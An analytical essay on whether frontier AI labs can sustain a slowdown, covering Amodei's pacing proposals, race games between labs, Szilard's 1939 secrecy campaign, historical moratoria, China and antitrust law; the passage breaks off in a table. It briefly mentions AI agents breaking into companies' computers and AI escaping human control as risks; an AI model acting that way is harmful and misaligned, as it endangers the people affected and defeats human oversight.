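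Sacks went further by suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure drew attention to the dangers of AI (Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). That claim would need support from documents or a witness, because Anthropic's general interest in regulation doesn't show that anyone arranged this particular resignation.

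### Karpf's objection and Amodei's sacrifices

Karpf's criticism is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on Amodei lying. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

His best example is the embedded evaluators. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of that, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to judge. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from people invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. The problem would remain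 even if everyone began with good intentions. A government could reduce it by paying the evaluators and giving them legal powers.

The public offering is weaker evidence. Selling shares doesn't make a model more dangerous, although the money can pay for faster development. The offering shows that Amodei was unwilling to give up every commercial opportunity for the sake of caution, which he never said he would do.

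Amodei bases his claim to have given up revenue and part of Anthropic's lead on a list he published in October, in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who has investigated AI companies. Mowshowitz sets out both men's lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's includes supporting SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, applying strict filters to biological questions, delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the US military.

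Calvin's nine items include deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the February decision to drop unilateral pauses. He also cited a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and defended the February change as necessary flexibility. He agreed the company could have handled the draft bill better. In his November essay, he wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

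Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices cost Anthropic a substantial amount, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The items Amodei listed also differ in how relevant they are to slowing down. Delaying Mythos is directly relevant. Refusing Chinese customers loses revenue without slowing the technology, and export controls may help Anthropic because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

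The military dispute is the cost most visible to outsiders. Semafor reported that officials were threatening to name Anthropic a supply chain risk, which "could be devastating for the company's bottom line". But a leaked memo in which Amodei insulted the president had encouraged the officials. He presumably did not choose the part of the cost that came from the leak, so that part is little evidence of his willingness to make sacrifices.

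Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) credits Anthropic's caution and refusal to bend with helping to establish its lead. If so, adding up lost sales can't measure the net effect of caution on the company, because caution also attracted some of its customers and best researchers. On the evidence available, Amodei is probably sincere about the danger and has accepted real losses, but he has not yet had to choose between caution and Anthropic's leading position.

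### What researchers want

Surveys of researchers can show whether the wish for slower progress extends beyond a few executives. Most AI researchers have careers in the field, so they have some self-interest, but few would profit from one company's lead.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which researchers chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity. They were instructed to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally", so nobody had to worry about falling behind a rival. Researchers still disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better, and fewer preferred a large change in either direction than a speed close to the current one.

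Their other answers suggest why. About 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, while 16% thought misunderstanding played little or no part. Yet 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Many researchers evidently wanted more safety work but not less progress. In 2023 they also had not yet seen AI agents break into other companies' computers.

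Newer evidence is more limited. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals, about two-thirds of them academics. Most of the safety researchers wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided and some preferred rapid development. There was little consensus within any group. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers and eighteen people from industry, too few for precise comparisons.

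Many more people signed the July 2026 statement, but they were self-selected. Mowshowitz discussed an estimate that 4% of the labs' staff had signed, and replied that the share was much higher among the most prominent staff. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never considered signing.

Even signing a letter doesn't reliably show what someone wants. *Why They're Worried* (2023) describes interviews with experts who had signed that year's letter calling for a six-month pause. Many thought such a pause was neither realistic nor the best solution, but signed because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention.

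The American public has been much less divided. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) cites a poll that gave people an argument for speed, that AI could make them healthier and happier, and an argument about its dangers. Of those polled, 82% preferred going "slowly and deliberately" and 8% wanted to speed up. Few of them stood to profit from Anthropic's lead, so people can want slower AI without a commercial motive. Most also had less to lose from delay than an enthusiast would.

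### Why motive matters more for whether restraint lasts

Whether a delay is right depends on the danger, the benefits lost by waiting, and what people do with the time. The advocate's motive changes none of these. If a 60-day wait before using a new model in AI research would prevent a disaster, it would do so even if Amodei had proposed it to hinder OpenAI.

Motive matters when the public has to take an advocate's word for something. An executive who says that unpublished tests are alarming deserves less trust if alarm would help the company. Motive can also affect the details of a proposed rule, such as where a threshold falls and which firms are exempt. The remedy is to check the evidence for the claim and the terms of the rule.

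Whether restraint will last is different, because it depends on what the people holding back will do when circumstances change. Suppose a company values the harm it avoids at m, gains s from restraint through its reputation or market position, and loses c by holding back. It will continue as long as

m + s > c.

Suppose c is 5 for two companies. The sincere one has an m of 6 and an s of 0, while the mostly self-interested one has an m of 1 and an s of 6.

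| What changes | Sincere company | Self-interested company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Holds back (6) | Holds back (7) |
| Restraint no longer brings any advantage | Holds back (6) | Stops holding back (1) |
| The danger turns out to be negligible | Stops holding back (0) | Holds back (6) |

At first, an observer would see no difference between a sincere company and a self-interested one. The sincere company's restraint lasts as long as the danger does, which is what the public should want. The self-interested company may abandon its restraint while the danger remains, or keep supporting a rule that no longer protects anyone.

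Yandle was mainly concerned with rules that outlive their purpose. He thought rules supported by both moral and commercial interests were very hard to repeal, because each resulted from a difficult political bargain. Their supporters could still lose interest if technology changed. Microwave and satellite links, for example, gave the telephone company AT&T better opportunities outside its protected monopoly than inside it. Companies that benefit from a law slowing AI could likewise defend it after the danger has passed, or stop supporting it while the danger is still growing.

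The more immediate risk with Anthropic's voluntary measures is that they will end too soon. Calvin's list included the company's comment, made after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better. But if its leaders believe the comment, their restraint may depend on staying ahead, even if their fear of the technology is sincere.

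## Why competition breaks restraint and when it does not

People who fear the technology they are building may still refuse to slow down because they expect a rival to carry on. A promise from the rival to slow down, even if they believed it, would not always help. Some would slow down too, but others would use the chance to get ahead.

### Two laboratories

Suppose two laboratories each choose between pacing their work and racing. The table gives invented scores for how well each choice turns out for the laboratory that makes it.

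| | If the other paces | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both laboratories do best when they both pace themselves, because safeguards keep up and they share the benefits. A laboratory that races alone takes the lead but puts itself in more danger, so its payoff is only 3. The laboratory left behind gets nothing.

This is an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to hold back too. If p is the chance that the other laboratory paces, pacing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Pacing is at least as good when

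4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3.

A laboratory should therefore go slowly if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If it is less sure, it should race, even though it would prefer that both went slowly.

If the prize for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), which is more than 4p for any p. The game is now a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both laboratories race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each by pacing. No level of trust can prevent this, because even a laboratory certain that its rival would pace would get 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing.

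If the prize for racing alone is t, a laboratory will hold back only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least 2/(6 − t). That threshold is 80% at a prize of 3.5 and 100% at a prize of 4. A modest increase in the prize can therefore ruin an agreement that had seemed safe.

People often call a race a prisoner's dilemma without checking whether it is one. Axios did so in July 2026, explaining that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but that any lab slowing alone risks defeat. Both statements are also true of an assurance game, in which a lab would hold back if it were sure that the others would too. The race is a prisoner's dilemma only if a lab would race even then. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the payoffs assumed in the usual case for racing, under which racing is always the better choice, and disputes them, partly because one side's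 racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

### What turns one game into the other

Anything that lowers the payoff for racing alone can turn a dilemma back into an assurance game. If a funder would punish a lone racer with a loss worth 2, that payoff would fall from 5 back to 3. It also helps to raise the payoff for the laboratory left behind. If it got 1 instead of 0, perhaps because the winner shared its results, the trust needed in the first game would fall from two-thirds to a half.

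Whether rivals hold back also depends on how they see the shared danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states think the harm from a catastrophe would far outweigh the value of winning, both pause. If they think the harm would be smaller, and the winner takes nearly everything, both race. Between these cases, they face an assurance game, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Racing is most tempting when the two are nearly level, because a little corner-cutting can then decide who wins.

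The model also allows an outcome that the two-laboratory game leaves out, in which a state that is well ahead may prefer to pause while the state behind races for the chance to overtake it. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligence, and the paper's conclusion that self-interest could produce one depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. An alarming accident could therefore change the game by changing that belief, even if the technology stayed the same.

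Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like. Safety improves at a fixed rate, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would end both firms' profits for good. Each firm cares only about profit, which grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Two cutoffs for the danger of racing then matter:

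(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

Below the lower cutoff, the firms race. Between the two cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last, as in the assurance game. Above the higher cutoff, pacing can last, but the firms cannot keep racing at full speed forever, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while.

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety moving at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety moves at nine-tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support pacing. Faster safety work helps because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. But the firms also need to start pacing before they get far ahead of safety. Otherwise, they lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so they keep racing.

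Hidden work makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can race for a time L before its rival finds out, it builds a lead of L(1 − g) that the rival may never close. Between the two cutoffs, pacing generally lasts only if L is short enough, so Fudenberg and Koh think firms could gain from letting outside evaluators see their unreleased work.

This assumes that the firms know how dangerous racing is and that a disaster would ruin both. Firms that expected other people to bear most of the harm would have much less reason to hold back.

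People may not calculate in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. Players were no more careful when this chance could reach 90% than when it could reach only 60%. They tended to choose unsafe development after a rival had done so and when they had fallen behind, though these two patterns come from analyses that were not planned in advance. A setback hurt only the player who had risked it, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a shared catastrophe. It suggests that a warning about the size of a risk may achieve little while a rival is visibly developing unsafely.

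### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

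Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e on average, so the shortcut gains it εse/µ. The shortcut also adds a risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team was going to win anyway, which happens one time in n. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

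s = µ / (en),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

Adding teams makes the race less safe. When a team has many rivals, its own shortcut is less likely to cause the disaster, but the shortcut improves its chances of winning by just as much as it would with few rivals. With e and µ both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

Now suppose every team knows every other team's ability. The most capable team can see how close the runner-up is, and it gives up just enough safety that the runner-up has nothing to gain by trying to overtake it. If the gap between them is Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, so a close race is very dangerous. With the same values of e and µ, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

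Adding teams can make disaster less likely. If each team knows only its own ability, the weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When skill matters much more than shortcuts, say with µ at 10 and e still at 1, the formulas give a 1.3% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five. Reducing enmity helps in every version of the model. For two teams that know nobody's ability, with µ at 1, halving e cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero.

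The finding about knowledge seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who found that openness helps, but the two models make different assumptions. Teams in the older model choose their level of safety once and cannot react afterwards, so a team that learns a rival is close can only use that to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so a firm that expects to be caught gains less by racing. Inspections can therefore support an agreement to hold back, while news of a rival's progress may do harm if there is no agreement to enforce.

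### When the most optimistic person decides

Restraint can fail even if nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom could start a project alone. If each acts on their own judgment, the project will go ahead more often than it should, because one person who overrates it is enough to start it.

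Suppose a project would do harm, and each person able to start it has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If only one person could start it, the chance that it goes ahead is 5%. With ten people judging independently, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and with twenty it is 64%. The increase is smaller if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared this with an auction, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Someone about to do what all their colleagues have declined to do should likewise wonder whether they have overrated it.

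As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. A summary on the EA Forum lists three ways to follow it: decide as a group, talk to the others first, or defer to them. But *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the three philosophers conceded that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a good objection to making conformity a general rule, since lone dissenters are sometimes right. It is weaker when the act is irreversible, because a group that has waited too long can still go ahead later.

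### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1939, physicists had just learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee living in New York, tried to get physicists in America, Britain and France to agree to keep such results from Germany, and had to deal with both rivalry and optimism.

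Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" In Szilard's recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not a remote possibility "if it means that we may die of it".

#### Who agreed, and who didn't

By mid-March, Szilard and Fermi had each found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. They sent their results to the journal *Physical Review* but asked it to delay printing them. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted the majority's wish. Others joined quickly, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, two prominent British physicists, promised support, as did a competing group in Washington. The editor of *Physical Review* helped the organisers contact anyone else who was interested. Niels Bohr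 doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

On 31 March the organisers cabled Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. They proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, that the journals delay printing them, and that cooperating laboratories exchange copies privately. The journals would record who had discovered what first, so nobody would lose credit by waiting. In terms of the game, this reduced the reward for publishing alone.

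Joliot's group replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They then decided to publish, partly because Joliot believed in open science and the group thought any bomb was many years away. They also feared that someone else would publish first and that they would then struggle to raise money for nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees were behind the pact, and they could hardly believe that everyone would keep it. Fermi had written to Joliot in February about his own uranium work without mentioning secrecy.

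A mistaken American news report that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery made matters worse. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, gives a slightly different reason for Joliot's refusal: *Physical Review* had printed a letter because it arrived before all the Americans had joined.

Joliot's group in France believed that scientists everywhere were working on the problem. According to Weart, only the Columbia group was doing the same kind of experiment. An agreement between the two laboratories might have been enough, but the French thought they needed to trust many more.

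The Americans then published too. Szilard recalls that George Pegram, who had to decide for Columbia, was persuaded to publish when he learned that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results, which made secrecy seem pointless. But that physicist had promised Szilard to keep them secret.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

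#### How secrecy later held

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on nuclear fission, but American papers continued to appear. In February 1940 Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor, partly to bargain with the government. Albert Einstein told the government that Szilard would publish the paper if officials took no interest in the work.

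That spring, Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret after Pegram asked him to. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption, got the wrong answer and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

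In June 1940, *Physical Review* published a paper describing the first step towards making plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee would circulate sensitive papers privately, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks his committee controlled everything American scientists published on fission, with no government participation. APS News (2024) reports that the withheld studies did not appear until 1946.

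Breit's plan gave authors the same protection as Szilard's, but by then German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, a leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The plan also needed far fewer people to cooperate, since scientists in the countries at war were already silent and nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal.

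The physicists withheld information but continued their research and pressed the government to pay for more of it. Their success is good evidence that journals can stop publication, but not that scientists can stop an experiment. Authors have to send a paper to an editor to get it published, but a laboratory may be able to run an experiment without anyone outside knowing.

### Six conditions that favour restraint

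The games and the cases suggest six conditions that make restraint more likely to last.

Restraint is easier to sustain when few actors are able to race. Suppose a laboratory is 90% sure that each rival will pace, the rivals decide independently, and one racer is enough to leave everyone else behind. The laboratory can then be 73% sure that three rivals will all pace, but only 66% sure that four will. In the first game, it should therefore pace if it has three rivals and race if it has four.

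*Visible violations.* People trust one another more when they would notice cheating, and a cheat whom rivals soon catch gains only a short lead.

When everyone needs the same funder, journal or supplier, that body can by itself remove the reward for racing. It has no such power over those who can do without it, as Genentech did without federal grants.

Restraint is more likely to hold when the stop is short and has a set end date. If there is a 2% chance each month that somebody resumes work early, a seven-month stop has an 87% chance of holding, while a five-year stop has a 30% chance. People also sacrifice less if they know when they can start again.

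*Little money at stake.* A valuable product raises the prize for racing alone, and investors may insist on pursuing it.

*Another route to the benefit.* People who can get most of what they want in a safer way lose little by holding back.

Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, examined twelve historical moratoria, on subjects from whaling to human cloning. They argue that a voluntary moratorium can succeed by coordinating people who would not stop alone and putting pressure on the reluctant, and that funders or regulators make this easier. They add that a moratorium meant to manage a risk must not block the research needed to measure it. Moratoria on recombinant DNA and altered viruses could easily allow such research, because people could study laboratory containment without doing the dangerous experiments.

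They also describe moratoria that lasted. In 2016 every nuclear-armed state except North Korea was observing a moratorium on nuclear tests, although no comprehensive ban was in force. A moratorium with no end date can therefore last, at least when each side can detect violations and restraint has become the accepted norm.

The table applies the six conditions to the cases that came before the calls to slow AI.

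| Case | Few able actors | Visible violations | Chokepoint | Short, defined stop | Little money at stake | Another route | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Yes | Yes | Journals, but not all had joined | No | No | Private exchange of papers | Failed within weeks |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Journals | No | No, but war mattered more | Private exchange of papers | Held until after the war |
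| DNA moratorium, 1974 | Yes | Partly | Funders | Yes | Mostly | Other DNA experiments | Held |
| DNA guidelines during the insulin race | Several groups | Not quickly | Funders, but not for companies | No | No | A gene made by chemists | Mostly held, with a serious breach |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | Yes | Partly | Some funders | At first | Yes | Disputed | Held for a year |
| US virus funding pause, 2014 | No | Yes, through grants | Federal money | No | Yes | Disputed | Held, but only for federal money |
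| Nanotechnology guidelines, 2000 | Nobody yet | Doubtful | None | No | No | Factories without replicators | Never tested |
| Heritable gene editing, from 2015 | No | Often only after a birth | Laws and patents in some places | No | At first | Usually embryo selection | One known breach |
| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Nobody yet | Partly | Funders | No | So far | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Not yet tested |

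The two rows on DNA are the most useful to compare because they involve many of the same people in the same field, only a few years apart. They differ most in the length of the stop and the money at stake, which probably helps explain why the moratorium held but a leading laboratory broke the guidelines.

Heritable gene editing meets few of the listed conditions, yet there has been only one known breach of restraint. This may be because embryo selection offers an alternative. If so, having an alternative can make up for the lack of several other conditions.

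This table can't confirm the list, because most of the list comes from the same cases. A fairer test would have to use technologies that the list isn't based on.

### Technologies that people left undeveloped

AI Impacts has collected cases that can serve as such a test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harm that would mostly fall on others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew lessons from three cases that his colleague Jeffrey Heninger had studied:

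- *Geoengineering*, here mainly the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even small experiments.
- *Nuclear power*, which many countries have banned or restricted, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year.
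- *Human challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for that disease until regulators had approved several vaccines.

Two of the six conditions, few capable actors and a short stop, do badly in this test. Many governments could pay for geoengineering or build reactors. None of the three stops was short, and some have lasted for decades. Both conditions probably matter most for voluntary agreements among rivals. A regulator or an ethics board that can refuse permission doesn't need every competitor to trust the others, and it doesn't have to set an end date.

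Visible violations and chokepoints better explain why restraint held in these cases. A power station is impossible to hide, and a drug company needs approval from the bodies that would object to an unauthorised trial. Korzekwa adds that regulators reliably say no because they receive much more blame for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful. Each case also had an alternative, since countries could cut emissions or burn coal, and companies could test vaccines in the usual way. These alternatives were often slower or more harmful, so a substitute may only need to be acceptable to the people who decide.

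Restraint is easier when no single actor can capture much of the money. This is more accurate than saying that little money must be at stake. The benefits of cleaner air or an earlier vaccine go to millions of people, and a company that can't charge for them has little reason to fight for permission. The sums in Korzekwa's cases were enormous, but he says it is unclear who could have collected them. He calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation.

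The geoengineering case also resembles the unilateralist's curse. Korzekwa credits one prestigious scientist with breaking the taboo on research, after which the number of papers grew more than twentyfold in two years. Experiments remained rare, so the community lost control over discussion well before it lost control over experiments.

The study also covers only three cases, which AI Impacts chose because somebody had held back. It has no similar cases in which restraint failed, so we can't tell whether chokepoints and substitutes were less common in those. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists many more possible cases, including airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, but its researchers had not investigated them. Much of the pressure in the three cases came from outsiders, such as opponents of nuclear power, rather than from enthusiasts.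 Restraint can also last when it is unwise, and Korzekwa himself thinks public support for current nuclear safety rules is "gravely mistaken".

The history people remember may be biased in the other direction. Maas (2022) argues in *Paths Untaken* that people notice the dangerous weapons countries built and overlook the ones they abandoned. He counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they gave up. But some of his other examples have little to do with caution. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet, and English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. A better test would start with technologies that looked tempting at the time, whatever happened to them later, and count how often people held back because they feared harm.

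## How far the earlier cases predict frontier AI

Restraint in the earlier cases tended to hold when a field met certain conditions, such as having few competitors and little money at stake. It is far from certain that those conditions helped cause the restraint, but if they did, the ones frontier AI meets should help predict whether AI labs will hold back.

### What frontier AI has and lacks

Frontier AI has few leading developers. In a 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, Amodei counted three to five American companies at or near the frontier and one in China. When subscribers to AI services sued over the slowdown in September 2026, they named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

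Even this many developers may be too many. In the first game between laboratories, a lab that was 90% sure that each of its three rivals would hold back had enough confidence to hold back too. If it also faces a Chinese developer that it thinks is 50% likely to race, its confidence that nobody will race falls to 36%, far below the two-thirds it needs. The least trusted developer therefore matters more than the number of developers.

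A big data centre is hard to hide, but someone looking at the building can't tell whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, which most proposals for pacing would still allow. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that Anthropic's conditions include labs in several countries stopping on the same terms and each being able to check the others. Evaluators inside American labs can reassure those labs about one another, but can't tell them what a Chinese lab is doing.

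AI has a better chokepoint than most of the earlier technologies, because frontier models need enormous numbers of advanced chips and few companies can make them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up. An Anthropic policy paper cites an estimate that the Chinese chip maker Huawei would reach 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in strict export controls, but even if the estimate were several times too low, Huawei would still be far behind.

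However, a chokepoint produces restraint only if whoever controls it wants restraint. The journals in 1940 and the NIH in 1974 wanted it. The US government has used its control over chips to hold back China, but not to slow American labs.

AI clearly doesn't meet the condition that little money is at stake. Karpf notes that Anthropic boasted of a potential $30 trillion market while preparing to sell shares. That number is a sales pitch, but even a thousandth of it would be $30 billion, far more than the insulin researchers were competing for when they broke their rules.

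Some of the benefits people want from faster AI research could come from existing models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defines pacing as running AI research below full speed while continuing to deploy the models. Hospitals and laboratories could gain a lot by making better use of the models they already have, much as chemists can make useful mirror molecules without making mirror bacteria. But pacing suits the public better than it suits an AI company, which may lose customers if a rival releases a better model.

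Only some proposals for slowing AI meet the last condition, a short stop with a set end. Anthropic's six-week delay roughly qualifies, but the many years of slowdown that Lifland wants do not.

AI looks more like the insulin race than the 1974 moratorium. If the comparison holds, labs will probably follow rules mostly when they barely hinder their work, and be tempted to break them when a valuable result is close.

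### China

In his September essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If those projects pulled ahead, he wrote, they would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes this passage to dispute it. Others, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Amodei was already conceding too much.

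Amodei's limit applies to how much progress the leader gives up, and a lead can last for a long time if the leader slows only slightly. Suppose the United States is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of China's speed. Its lead then runs out after

L / (1 − f) months.

A six-month lead lasts a year at half of China's speed and two years at three-quarters of it.

#### How long the lead is

Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Parrack also puts the American research lead at a few months, but argues that the more important lead is in computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China.

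A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Some research has to happen in sequence, so it does not speed up in proportion to computing power, and Parrack estimates that the American lab works about 1.9 times as fast when the two are equally capable. It could then slow to 53% of its full speed before the Chinese lab began to gain on it. Research that would have taken two years would take 3.8, without shortening the lead. The extra 1.8 years is about what Amodei hopes to gain, but far less than Lifland wants.

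If American labs really did research almost twice as fast, as this calculation implies, their lead should have been growing, yet Chinese labs have stayed close. According to The Decoder, Anthropic attributes this to Chinese labs smuggling chips and renting American computing power through data centres abroad. Parrack adds that China could copy American models or steal their weights, and wants American labs to use a slower pace to improve their security. A single Chinese project that pooled the country's chips would also reduce the American advantage.

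If Chinese labs keep up mainly by copying, an American slowdown may shorten the American lead less than Amodei fears, because a follower can copy only what the leader has already built. This reasoning would no longer hold once a Chinese lab could make the next advance by itself.

#### Whether China would gain too

A Chinese lab could lose control of its AI too, and Amodei evidently thinks it would be more likely to. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but, when discussing China, assumes that governments will keep control of it. If nobody can control the technology, a country gains nothing by building it first.

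Bauschard also cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to AGI. A slower American pace would give them less reason to hurry, and both countries would benefit from avoiding a war.

These are reasons for China to want a slowdown, but not necessarily one on American terms. A limit that slowed both countries equally would preserve the American lead. Amodei also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates, so China would be limiting its AI research without getting more chips in return. China might reasonably ask for different terms.

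The autumn 2026 talks did not produce such a bargain. After a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

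A hotline could help each government learn that the other is worried, which matters in an assurance game, but it wouldn't let either inspect the other's labs. The moratorium on nuclear tests lasted in part because each side could detect the other's tests, and neither country has an equivalent way to detect a forbidden training run.

### When rivals agree to slow down

The other obstacle the labs name is American competition law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few types, including agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. Customers pay more when oil companies agree to pump less oil, and an agreement between AI companies not to develop better models would leave their customers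 with a worse product than competition would have given them.

The subscribers argue roughly this in their lawsuit, which they filed six days after Amodei's September essay. Their evidence is largely that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei the day he published it. Public agreement that an industry should slow down seems weak evidence of a binding deal, particularly since the companies announced no common speed. But such statements can still get the labs sued within days.

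Felstead explains that the risk depends on how the labs arrange a pause:

| What the labs do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself to pause, under public pressure | Low, because they have made no agreement |
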